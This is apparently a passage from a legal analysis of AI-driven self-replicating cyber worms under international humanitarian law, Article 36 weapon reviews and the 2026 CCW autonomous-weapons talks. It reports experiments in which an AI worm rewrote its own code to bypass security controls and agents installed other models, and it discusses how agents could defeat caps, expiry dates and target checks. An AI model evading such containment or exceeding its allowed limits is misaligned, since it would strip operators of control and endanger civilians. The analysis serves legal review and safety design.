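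The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no state has tried. Stuxnet went unreported for about three years. An AI-driven worm might also be hard to recognise, since an analyst who saw only its actions could mistake it for a skilled human intruder. Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release destructive worms.

### Shutdown, choice of steps and containment

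The Toronto worm had no single point where anyone could stop it. If defenders cleaned some machines, the remaining copies divided the work among themselves and could reinfect the cleaned machines. Zhou and Freeman expect the same difficulty with household devices.

Whether an operator can stop an AI agent after releasing it depends partly on the agent's design. In Palisade's tests, the Claude and GPT agents ran on their developers' servers, so those companies could have ended the attack by cutting them off. A military could likewise keep the model on its own servers and disconnect the copies to stop them. But such an agent needs a connection to those servers. On an isolated network like the one at Natanz, it would have to carry its own model, and its operator could not shut it down remotely.

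The worm also chose its attack steps as it ran. Its makers supplied a goal, some tools and general guidance, and the model worked out how to enter each machine, so they could not write out its route beforehand. Over the 15 runs, it captured an average of 23.1 machines, plus or minus 3.9. An operator might therefore know roughly how far the agent would spread on a familiar network without knowing which machines it would reach. Whether that is enough for a lawful attack depends on what counts as predictable effects under the law.

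The Toronto team contained its worm by enforcing every limit from outside the virtual machines. Without being told to, the worm had rewritten its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers concluded that no limit within the agent's reach was reliable. They blocked outgoing traffic, replaced the internet with a stored imitation and isolated the servers. Another service prevented the worm from starting by accident anywhere else.

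A military could use few of these measures on an enemy's network, because it would not control the computers there. The last measure comes closest to being usable, since each copy might be required to confirm that it was in a permitted place before it ran. But this check would also stop copies that had lost contact, and an agent able to rewrite its own code might remove the check. None of these experiments tested whether such a limit would hold on machines the operator does not control.

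## Can an agent that adapts after release be reviewed and kept within the law?

A lawyer can review an adaptive agent without knowing exactly how it will act, as long as someone can show where its harm will stop. The ICRC doubts that anyone can show this for a weapon that learns after release, but some military lawyers think it is possible for at least some software. Both sides accept that a weapon is unlawful if its user cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. They disagree about how well the user must understand the software to limit its effects.

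### The ICRC's argument about learning weapons

In Part V.B of its position paper on autonomous weapons (October 2025, updated December 2025), the ICRC compares using opaque weapons to blind firing. A user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and so has no control over its effects. If machine learning can also change the weapon during an attack, the weapon may use force in ways the user did not foresee.

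The summary added in the updated edition is cautious about whether this makes a weapon indiscriminate. The main text is firmer, still describing opaque weapons as "indiscriminate by nature" and saying that learning swarms "would likely be" indiscriminate.

The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a legal assessment after that. This makes the test stricter, since the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation. For a worm, the user would have to make that judgment for every machine that any copy might damage, for as long as any copy keeps running.

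Most AI agents do not learn in the strict sense after release, because their weights stay fixed, but their behaviour can still change. The worm in the Toronto experiment rewrote its own code, and some of the small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests got better at copying themselves after earlier copies left them notes. The ICRC is concerned with changes in how a weapon functions, so new notes and rewritten code should count as much as new weights. An agent that does not change but meets an unfamiliar machine is a harder case, because it functions as it did when it was reviewed, but nobody has tested how it reacts to that machine.

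### Unpredictable behaviour and unpredictable effects

The main reply to the ICRC is that IHL limits a weapon's effects, not how the weapon achieves them. Suppose an agent's task is to disable the radar software in an air-defence headquarters. Nobody can predict whether it will get in through a printer, a mail server or a technician's laptop. Its effects are still predictable if it does no harm on the way and can damage only the radar software.

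The most developed version of this reply is a chapter on legal reviews by Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a weapons lawyer, in Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. They accept that a reviewer may be unable to identify the code that does the damage in advance, because the agent may choose or rewrite it. They would still allow the review to go ahead if the effects are known and no rule specifically prohibits the method the agent selects. They add that IHL does not require a weapon's decisions to be explainable.

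Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reports a related view from a panel of experts in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The panel reasoned that an operation counts as an attack because of its consequences, so the use of AI may be irrelevant. This supports only part of the reply, because it doesn't address whether the attacker can control the attack. The panel also thought that states relying more on AI must do more to account for machine error, and that commanders must watch for unintended behaviour.

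The ICRC's argument is weakest where it assumes that users must be able to explain a weapon in order to direct it. If an agent has picked the right machine in thousands of realistic trials, its user may be able to predict its choices without being able to explain any of them. Even a completely opaque agent cannot strike a civilian system if it is confined to a network that has none. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule is closer to this position, since it would require users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". But the ICRC still thinks that users must understand how the weapon works to make such a prediction.

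The reply has a different weakness. A worm's route is hard to separate from its effects because the worm runs on every machine it passes through. Without knowing the route, nobody can predict which machines will slow down under the load of an AI model. An agent that cannot get past a civilian router might crash it. Tattersall and Copeland concede that similar code can have very different effects on different devices, and that assessing effects does not settle what they would be in an environment as complex as cyberspace.

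Tattersall and Copeland therefore set a minimum condition for any review, which is that the effects can be predicted or limited. This is close to the ICRC's test. The main practical difference is that the ICRC expects learning weapons to fail, while Tattersall and Copeland would let the developer try to prove that a particular one passes. Their approach fits the wording of Article 51(4) better, because paragraph (c) is about limiting effects and does not mention explanation. But a developer will find it hard to prove that an agent with general-purpose tools passes, because the agent could do many kinds of damage that the developer never intended.

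### What an Article 36 review would examine

A state's duty to review a new weapon under Article 36 applies from the first study of the weapon until the armed forces adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), the international lawyer Russell Buchan stresses that a state buying a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

Article 36 does not prescribe a review procedure, so Tattersall and Copeland propose one in nine parts. Reviewers start with the design. For software like Stuxnet, they would examine how it spreads, what triggers the payload, what the payload does and how the target system works. For an AI agent, they would also need to know how it makes and carries out decisions, how far it can adapt, and how a person can override it.

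The second part defines the weapon's normal or expected use. Reviewers don't have to imagine every misuse, and their task is narrower because states usually build cyber tools for one operation. An adaptive agent is harder to review because it may change its method, and therefore its use, after the reviewers have approved it. The description of its use therefore has to cover what the agent may change as well as what it does at first.

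In the third part, reviewers decide whether the software is a new weapon, means or method, and which components they must examine. International law gives little guidance on components. One option is to review only those that directly enable combat functions, such as selecting and attacking a target. For a worm, such a review would be seriously incomplete because, as Tattersall and Copeland note, it would leave out the mechanism that spreads the software.

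A better option for self-propagating agents is the risk-based approach that the aviation and car industries use for safety-critical software. Reviewers would examine any component that could cause significant harm, including the spreading mechanism and any code the agent leaves behind. Tattersall and Copeland compare this leftover code to explosive remnants of war.

The next five parts are legal tests. Reviewers look for a treaty or customary rule on the particular weapon, then apply the general rules against unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe environmental damage. No specific rule bans autonomous cyber capabilities, though a state might treat some as booby traps. Reviewers also consider other international law, domestic law and the Martens Clause, which invokes humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Buchan regards the clause as an aid to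 interpreting IHL rather than a separate test.

An agent that selects targets also needs a more demanding review than a rifle does. A reviewer can normally presume that soldiers will use a lawful weapon lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption no longer holds once software carries out targeting decisions. The reviewer must then check whether the agent can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as far as its task requires. IHL sets no numerical threshold for certainty and requires only what is reasonable. Programmers need a number, so a state might require, for example, 98 or 99 per cent certainty that a target is military.

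In the ninth part, the reviewers approve the weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. Buchan suggests restricting an AI system to defensive use or to stable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may conclude that the armed forces cannot use the system at all.

Few outsiders would be able to check the result of a review, because states usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry them out. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, it deliberately left cyber capabilities out of its directive on autonomous weapons.

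### When a change requires a new review

Lawyers agree that a major change to a weapon requires a new review, but they disagree on how to apply this rule to software that changes itself. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), propose borrowing the Tallinn Manual's standard, which requires a new review for significant changes but not for minor ones that do not alter the operational effects. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. The ICRC would require a new review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

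Buchan also requires a material change before a new review is needed, and rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life. For example, software that defends a state's own network would need a new review if someone modified it to pursue intruders into their networks, but a lighter version of a drone that does the same job would not. Australia's official guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Rain Liivoja reports in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that support for a life-cycle approach recurred throughout that year's conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn.

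The ICRC's standard works reasonably well for deciding which of an agent's changes matter. Switching to a different way into a military server is a minor change if the side effects are the same, but starting to attack a new type of machine or altering the agent's own stop condition is significant.

But a new review after release may come too late under any of these standards. The agent may be inside an enemy network with no link to its operator, and different copies may have changed in different ways. Vestner and Borgesano suggest repeated reviews, even during hostilities, and describe how Germany combines legal reviews of cyber tools with the planning of each operation. Both practices would help before the next release, but not with copies already out of contact.

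The reviewer of a self-propagating agent therefore has to approve a range of possible changes in advance. The developer might show, for instance, that the agent can change how it enters a machine but not which machines it may damage. If the developer cannot say what the agent can change, the reviewer does not know what they would be approving and should refuse.

### What testing can show

Tattersall and Copeland propose a repeated cycle of tests. Reviewers first examine the code and, where relevant, the training data. They then run the agent in a controlled virtual environment and on a cyber range, a simulated network for training and experiments. They may also run live tests and use a physical scale model of the target network. Testing matters more for cyber tools than for most weapons, because a tool built for one operation is unlikely to send back data on how it performed.

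Testing can establish how often an agent makes mistakes under the conditions tested, but rare mistakes take many trials to measure. A state would need about 3,000 independent trials without harm to a civilian system to be 95 per cent confident that its agent causes such harm in no more than one case in 1,000. The Toronto worm captured fewer than 350 machines across all 15 runs, and those captures were not independent, because the runs used the same network.

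Even 3,000 clean trials would be evidence only about machines like those in the tests. Vestner and Borgesano note that realistic simulation is particularly difficult for both cyber tools and AI. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that without an explanation of how a system reaches its output, reviewers find it hard to assess its reliability or foresee the consequences of using it. Buchan warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may reflect luck. Even if IHL does not require explanations, they are worth having because they help a reviewer judge whether the results will hold outside the tests.

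An enemy can also make the results misleading. Buchan describes how someone might change how a school bus looks so that an AI system mistakes it for a military vehicle. A network's owner could similarly relabel machines to confuse an agent. A reviewer can test the agent against known tricks, but not against those the enemy invents after capturing a copy.

### Release without real-time human control

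Without real-time human control, an autonomous cyber attack would probably be lawful only in very narrow circumstances. The commander would need to have confirmed in advance that the target was military, and the agent would have to be able to identify it from technical data. The target would have to be unconnected to civilian systems, and its network stable enough that civilian harm could be ruled out beforehand. The agent would also have to be predictable and stop in case of doubt.

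Ruling out civilian harm is stricter than the proportionality rule, which allows some expected harm. But a commander who cannot watch the attack cannot revise the estimate of harm or call the attack off, so it makes sense to require a wider margin at the start. The conditions also remove much of the reason for using an adaptive agent, because adaptation is most useful on unfamiliar and changing networks, where unsupervised release is hardest to justify.

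The duty to take precautions covers only what is feasible, but the ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. A commander may therefore not be able to excuse a lack of supervision by arguing that nobody can supervise thousands of copies working at machine speed. If human operators could achieve the same result through an ordinary intrusion and stop in time, the commander may have to choose that instead. Where supervision is impossible, the ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it, though these features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

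### Which limits could an agent defeat?

A limit is much stronger if it is outside the agent's control. An instruction not to attack hospitals works only if the agent follows it and can recognise a hospital. Disconnecting a cable requires neither, though it fails if the agent finds another connection. Stuxnet's code could not rewrite its own target check or expiry date, but an adaptive agent might be able to rewrite both.

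*Target checks* do the most to protect civilians, because they prevent damage even after a worm has escaped. In a worm with fixed code, the check controls the payload, the only part meant to do damage. An AI agent that can issue commands on a machine may be able to delete files or stop services without a payload, and a check on the payload would not prevent this. The designer would also have to restrict the agent's tools. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars. That would exclude most dual-use servers, because their status depends on how people are using them at the time.

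*Network boundaries* define where an agent may go. A list of permitted addresses is easy to test, but an agent could cross the boundary by mistake or find a route the list does not cover. The boundary is strongest where the operator controls the equipment that enforces it, which is unlikely on an enemy's network.

*Expiry dates* limit how long a worm can do harm, but not how much damage it does in that time. The Shai-Hulud worm published more than 600 malicious package versions in about an hour, so an expiry date a month away would have made little difference. An agent that can change a machine's clock or its own code could also postpone its expiry.

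*A cap on generations* stops an agent from copying itself after a set number of generations. Each copy carries a counter and passes a higher number to the copies it makes. The cap also needs a limit on how many copies each one may make, because otherwise even a few generations can produce a very large number. An agent could defeat the cap by resetting the counter or by building a copy of itself without one.

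*Recall* lets an operator respond to something nobody foresaw, but the signal may not reach every copy. A safer design makes each copy stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Keeping the AI model on the operator's servers would also help, but the agent might install another model, as the Claude and GPT agents did in Palisade's tests.

A ban on learning after release would keep the agent closer to the version that reviewers tested. To be effective, it would have to cover saved notes and rewritten code as well as weights. The ban would be hard to enforce from inside the agent, since an agent that can write files can also save notes. Even with a ban, the agent could behave unpredictably on machines where nobody had tested it.

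Several limits are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If a target check, an expiry date and a generation counter are all in the same file, an agent that rewrites the file could remove all three. For a network that the operator cannot reach, the best combination is probably a restricted set of tools, a payload that the agent cannot alter, and a requirement that the agent regularly receive permission to continue. This would make the agent somewhat less useful militarily, because copies that lost contact would stop.

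### How errors multiply across generations

A weapon that copies itself can turn a small error rate into a large number of errors. Suppose each copy of an agent makes three more and then stops copying, and each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming a civilian system. The first copy is followed by 3, then 9, then 27. After *g* further generations, the total number of copies is (3^(*g*+1) − 1) / 2.

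| Generations after the first | Total copies | Expected civilian systems harmed | Chance of harming at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 364 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 7 | 3,280 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 88,573 | 89 | Almost 100% |

The agent is as accurate in the last row as in the first. Tattersall and Copeland cite a US Defense Science Board finding that conventional munitions are typically 95 to 99 per cent reliable. That figure measures whether a munition works as intended, not whether it spares civilians, but next to it one error in 1,000 would probably look impressive in a review. A reviewer who considered only the error rate per copy might approve the agent.

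Stopping the copying earlier prevents more errors than a modest gain in accuracy. Two-thirds of the copies belong to the last generation, so stopping at nine generations instead of ten cuts the total to 29,524. Making the agent ten times more accurate would reduce the expected errors after ten generations from 89 to about nine, but roughly two more generations would cancel the improvement.

The total also depends heavily on how many new copies each copy makes. Ten generations would produce 2,047 copies if each made two instead of three, and about 1.4 million if each made four. An operator who is unsure whether the agent will average two or four copies on an unfamiliar network cannot give a useful estimate of how far it will spread.

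The model leaves out networks running out of vulnerable machines, copies trying to infect the same targets, failed attempts and defenders' responses, all of which would slow the spread. The Toronto worm went through as many as seven generations but put working copies on only about 20 of 33 machines. On a small closed network, the number of machines is a far better guide to the spread than the formula.

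Other omissions make the model too optimistic. The error rate would probably rise as the agent left a military network and met more civilian machines. Errors would also be correlated, because copies of the same AI model tend to make the same mistake. If they misidentify one brand of hospital server, they may damage every such server they reach. This could make the worst case much worse without changing the average. Copies whose stop mechanism failed would keep multiplying after the others stopped, so they could become a growing share of the total. The model also ignores how serious each error is, counting a damaged payroll computer and a damaged ventilator as one error each.

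Article 51(4)(c) requires that a weapon's effects be limited, but it does not require the weapon to be free of errors. If a reliable cap stops the agent after five generations and lets each copy make at most three more, the commander can expect at most 364 copies and weigh the likely harm against the military advantage. The cap also satisfies much of the control test, because it determines when the spread must end. It does not guarantee that the attack is proportionate, since a single error at a hospital could cause excessive harm if the military gain is small.

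Without a reliable cap or a closed network, the commander has no total to use in that calculation. Even if the error rate per copy is very low, the expected harm keeps growing with the number of copies. If each error does serious damage and nothing else stops the spread, the effects are not limited in the way paragraph (c) requires. The same applies to an agent that can remove its own cap, unless the developer can show that something the agent cannot alter would stop it.

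## Would the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva cover software agents?

The definition that governments agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 could cover a software agent that picks its own targets and can kill people. It would probably leave out a worm that can only erase data. The agreement doesn't bind any state, and in November 2026 governments put off until 2028 the question of whether new rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

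The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which states add protocols on particular weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they gave a group of governmental experts (GGE) a mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. It worked from what delegates call the rolling text, a series of drafts by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

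### Does an agent fit the definition?

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The final version, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), refers to weapons and components "operating together" and adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

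An agent can meet the requirement of a *weapon* in two ways. It may be the weapon itself, if code can be a weapon, which Biller and Schmitt deny. It may also be a technological component that controls a physical weapon, such as software that picks targets for armed drones. The second way does not depend on whether code can be a weapon.

An agent that breaks into an enemy missile battery and fires it is a harder case. Under the December wording, a state could have argued that the agent and the battery were not functionally integrated, since nobody had designed them to work together. Sari thinks the new phrase, "operating together", allows much looser combinations, whose parts may change with the circumstances and may be impossible to list in advance. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari's reading fits the new words better, and it would cover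 the hijacked battery.

The new wording would also cover many things that are not weapons. The old wording did not treat a weather station that supplied data to a missile battery as part of the weapon system, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, an agent that only maps enemy networks and passes its findings to a missile unit might count as a component. Sari notes that states might then have to review such components under Article 36, and that it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this.

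The system must also *identify* and *select* its target. In the March 2026 session, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland, Panama and Brazil worried that the word "identify" would narrow the definition too much. An operator nearly always gives a weapon some description of its target, so a state could claim that a human had done the identifying. The December draft addressed this by including systems even if an operator sets the target's parameters.

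The final report adds an exclusion to the definition for systems where the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A United Nations transcript records that, shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair explained that "specific" covers a group of targets that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, but not a category within which the system decides what to strike.

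An agent ordered to disable every air-defence server it can find could therefore be a LAWS, but one ordered to disable three named servers at midnight would not be, even if it chose its whole route and copied itself through thousands of civilian machines. This is the most serious gap in the definition for self-propagating agents, because the negotiators were concerned with who picks the target, and a worm may do most of its harm to machines that nobody chose as targets.

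Neither version defines what it means to *engage* a target. In March 2026 France said the definition should cover systems that can "engage with fire", in the interpreter's English, which would exclude code if taken literally. But France also asked for a technologically neutral definition, and its position on cyber operations counts stopping a computer service as an attack, so it could hardly deny that an agent engages the server it disables. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them in response to information from sensors. An agent collects information about each machine, but a network query is not a sensor in the ordinary sense of the word, and a delete command is not force in the ordinary sense either.

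The word *lethal* caused more argument. Under the December draft, a system did not have to be capable of killing to count as a LAWS, and it still counted if its user only injured people or damaged objects with it. Brazil insisted that the definition must not exclude weapons for use against equipment, while Venezuela called lethality essential. The final wording is closer to Venezuela's view because its main sentence mentions loss of life.

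The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, which limits the effect of that change. The group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A system that can kill therefore meets the definition even when its operator uses it only to destroy equipment.

A worm with fixed code that can only wipe disks probably falls outside this definition, unless indirect deaths count, such as those caused by wiping an intensive care unit's disks. The phrase "results in" is broad enough to include such deaths, but the chair's explanation does not mention them.

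An AI agent could meet the capability test more easily, because its general-purpose tools might let it open the gates of a dam or switch off ventilators even if its operator wanted it only to delete files. If that potential is enough, nearly every capable agent that chooses its own targets could be a LAWS. Few governments can have intended this, and governments would probably resist it once someone pointed it out.

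The CCW does not define *conventional*. The word usually refers to anything other than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so software would qualify by default. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also covers a weapon that fires no projectile. But the December draft opened with bracketed words that confined the definition to the "scope of the application of the CCW", and Italy wanted to keep them. A government could use the phrase to argue that malware belongs in the UN's separate talks on information security.

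### Has anyone mentioned cyber tools?

None of the first nine delegations to speak about the definition in March 2026 said whether it covers cyber tools. France came closest, saying that a system could be a single physical unit or several components in different places. The December draft mentions machine learning and data sets but does not use the words "cyber" or "software".

The supporting events also dealt with physical weapons. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, wrote scenarios to help delegates apply international humanitarian law to lethal autonomous weapons systems. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes the scenarios as covering air, land and sea.

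The case for including software rests on the definition's neutral wording. The chair said that the definition "seeks to withstand the test of time", and Sweden joined France in asking for technological neutrality. If states put this wording into a treaty, a court would start from its ordinary meaning, which does not require a weapon to be a physical object.

But a government could reply that it had spent a decade discussing drones and missiles and never agreed to regulate malware. The United States would have a particularly strong case because it left cyber capabilities out of its own directive on autonomous weapons. The exclusion suggests that the US defence department saw that a general definition might otherwise cover them. Unless governments expressly mention software in the next round of talks, its status will probably remain open to dispute.

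### Which limits reached the final report?

The December draft contained several limits that would have suited self-propagating agents well. Some of them did not reach the final report.

| December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on inherently indiscriminate LAWS | Probably kept, as a restatement of existing law |
| Ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Lost as a separate ban, according to the ICRC |
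| Limits on target types, duration, area and scale | Kept |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | Kept in some form |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Kept, but only as far as feasible |
| Use against military objects only | Dropped by July 2026 |

The second ban would have made the most difference. The draft prohibited the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Article 51(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I mentions only limiting effects, so "anticipated" would have stated a further condition. The clause also applied to the circumstances of each use, so a state that released an agent on the open internet could not have defended itself by arguing that it would be harmless on a closed network.

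In August 2026 the ban was still in the draft report, as paragraph 32. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, along with a clause requiring LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view, these two provisions put the law's ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practical terms.

The text then changed in the final week. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November the ICRC listed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons as unfinished work. The ICRC said the ban had broad support but was left out of the final text.

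The negotiators may have replaced the ban with a weaker, general duty, since on the last evening Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among those phrased with "must". When the chair presented the report a week later, they mentioned a requirement that people can understand the anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement by understanding that an agent's effects are hard to predict, which would do little to protect a hospital the agent reaches.

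The draft addressed weapons that change after release mainly by requiring states to ensure that a LAWS could not significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation objected to the word "significantly". Their concern applies strongly to an agent that has lost contact with its operator, because no human is present to judge whether a change is significant.

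Türkiye stated for the record that the final clause allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. For software, the equivalents would be choosing a route and evading defenders. On that reading, an agent could rewrite its own code to get past a security control, as the worm in the Toronto experiment did, but it could not change its area, extend its expiry date or add a new class of target.

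For software, the limits on *duration and area* correspond to an expiry date and a list of permitted networks. The December draft also proposed limiting the number of engagements a LAWS could undertake by itself. This limit is harder to apply to software that copies itself, because it is unclear from the draft whether the copies count as one system or many. If each copy is a separate system with a limit of ten engagements, a thousand copies would be allowed ten thousand engagements in total.

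The deactivation requirement became weaker. The December draft called for timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both. The final report, according to 日本時事新聞, calls for states to make it possible, as far as feasible, to stop or disable a system. A state could argue that recalling an agent from an enemy's isolated network was not feasible, but it could not easily argue this about a built-in expiry date, which needs no connection.

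The restriction to military objects disappeared. The ICRC wanted to restore it in its own narrower form, limited to objects that are military by nature, because these are less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. If an army uses a telephone network for only a few days, an agent inside it may well strike after the network has become civilian again.

The December draft would also have gone beyond the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons, which covers only their use. Under its terms, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, though they could keep a minimum quantity for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation called this exception a loophole, while the chair explained that it came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A minimum quantity means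 little for software, since any number of copies can be made from one stored copy.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Whether it is sufficient for software agents depends on the ban that was dropped from the report, because without it the report adds useful precautions but no new ground for calling an agent unlawful.

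### What governments want

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It considers human control important but would let each state choose what form that control takes. A state could then release an agent with a preset target check and describe the check as human control.

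The United States also opposes a treaty. In 2023 it and several allies instead proposed draft articles based on existing IHL, including the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. Those articles would not settle whether a worm is indiscriminate by nature or only in some of its uses. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 for a non-binding instrument, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

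The point about revision is partly valid for software, because a treaty based on the AI agents of 2026 could become outdated, as the 1907 treaty on naval mines did. But a rule on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate would not depend on any particular technique, so the risk of becoming outdated is a reason to draft a treaty carefully more than a reason to choose a voluntary text.

China's 2022 working paper for the expert group is the most relevant to agents that change. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them:

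- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any stage of the mission
- nobody can terminate the mission once it has begun
- they kill indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances or target
- they evolve, learning from their environment and expanding their abilities beyond human expectations

An AI-driven worm without an off switch could have the second, third and fifth of these features, but most such worms would lack the two that concern killing. The natural reading seems to be that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five, in which case the ban would cover almost nothing a state would want to build. A designer could also avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even one that seldom reached the worm's copies. If any one feature were enough, the ban would be very broad. China welcomed the experts' report in September 2026, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could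 accept.

Since 2013, Pakistan has sought a ban on weapons that operate without human control. Such a ban would address self-propagating agents more directly than a rule about accuracy, because an agent that selects targets after losing contact would violate the ban even if it never made a mistake. Cuba would extend the ban to semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator supervises the selection and engagement of targets. That would cover an agent that proposes each step and waits for approval.

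Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but insisted that the report creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty. It pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and denied that accepting the word "must" meant accepting a rule as customary law. The report is therefore not proof that all 128 parties regard its contents as law.

The states that want a treaty are the largest group. In September 2025, 42 of them called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 accepted the experts' work as a basis. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number in favour of binding rules at 98. These counts measure slightly different things, but even the lowest is about a third of the parties. For software, a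 treaty's content would matter as much as its binding force. A protocol that only repeated the September report would oblige its parties to limit how long and where an agent operates, but might still let them release one whose effects they could not predict.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. They had several proposals to consider, and 日本時事新聞 compares these with the outcome.

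| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise text in a conference document | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 10 days a year |

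The seven states wanted to resolve the remaining disagreements in treaty negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. Russia had said in September that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News. The conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, and its final document does not record who objected.

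An all-night session ended early on 21 November. According to the *Guardian*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), countries are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, and the new mandate does not use the word "negotiate".

The verb "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, under which the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). From 2024 to 2026 they drafted elements of an instrument, but now they must draft the instrument itself and recommend to the parties in 2028 whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

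In its statement on 21 November, the ICRC cited signs that AI may act beyond the control of its developers and users as a reason to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons soon. That concern applies to software agents at least as much as to drones, and the new mandate leaves room to raise it. The experts are to consider how IHL applies to LAWS, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs further development. They next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. A government that wants the instrument to cover cyber agents could propose this then, although any other party could block the proposal.

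States could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to five to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Nine states, including China, abstained.

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Governments or press reports have linked all of them except Belarus to Stuxnet, WannaCry or NotPetya. These four states' votes may have had nothing to do with malware, but a protocol binds only the states that join it, and these four would be among the least likely to join.

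## What if the agent was not built as a weapon, or spreads outside a war?

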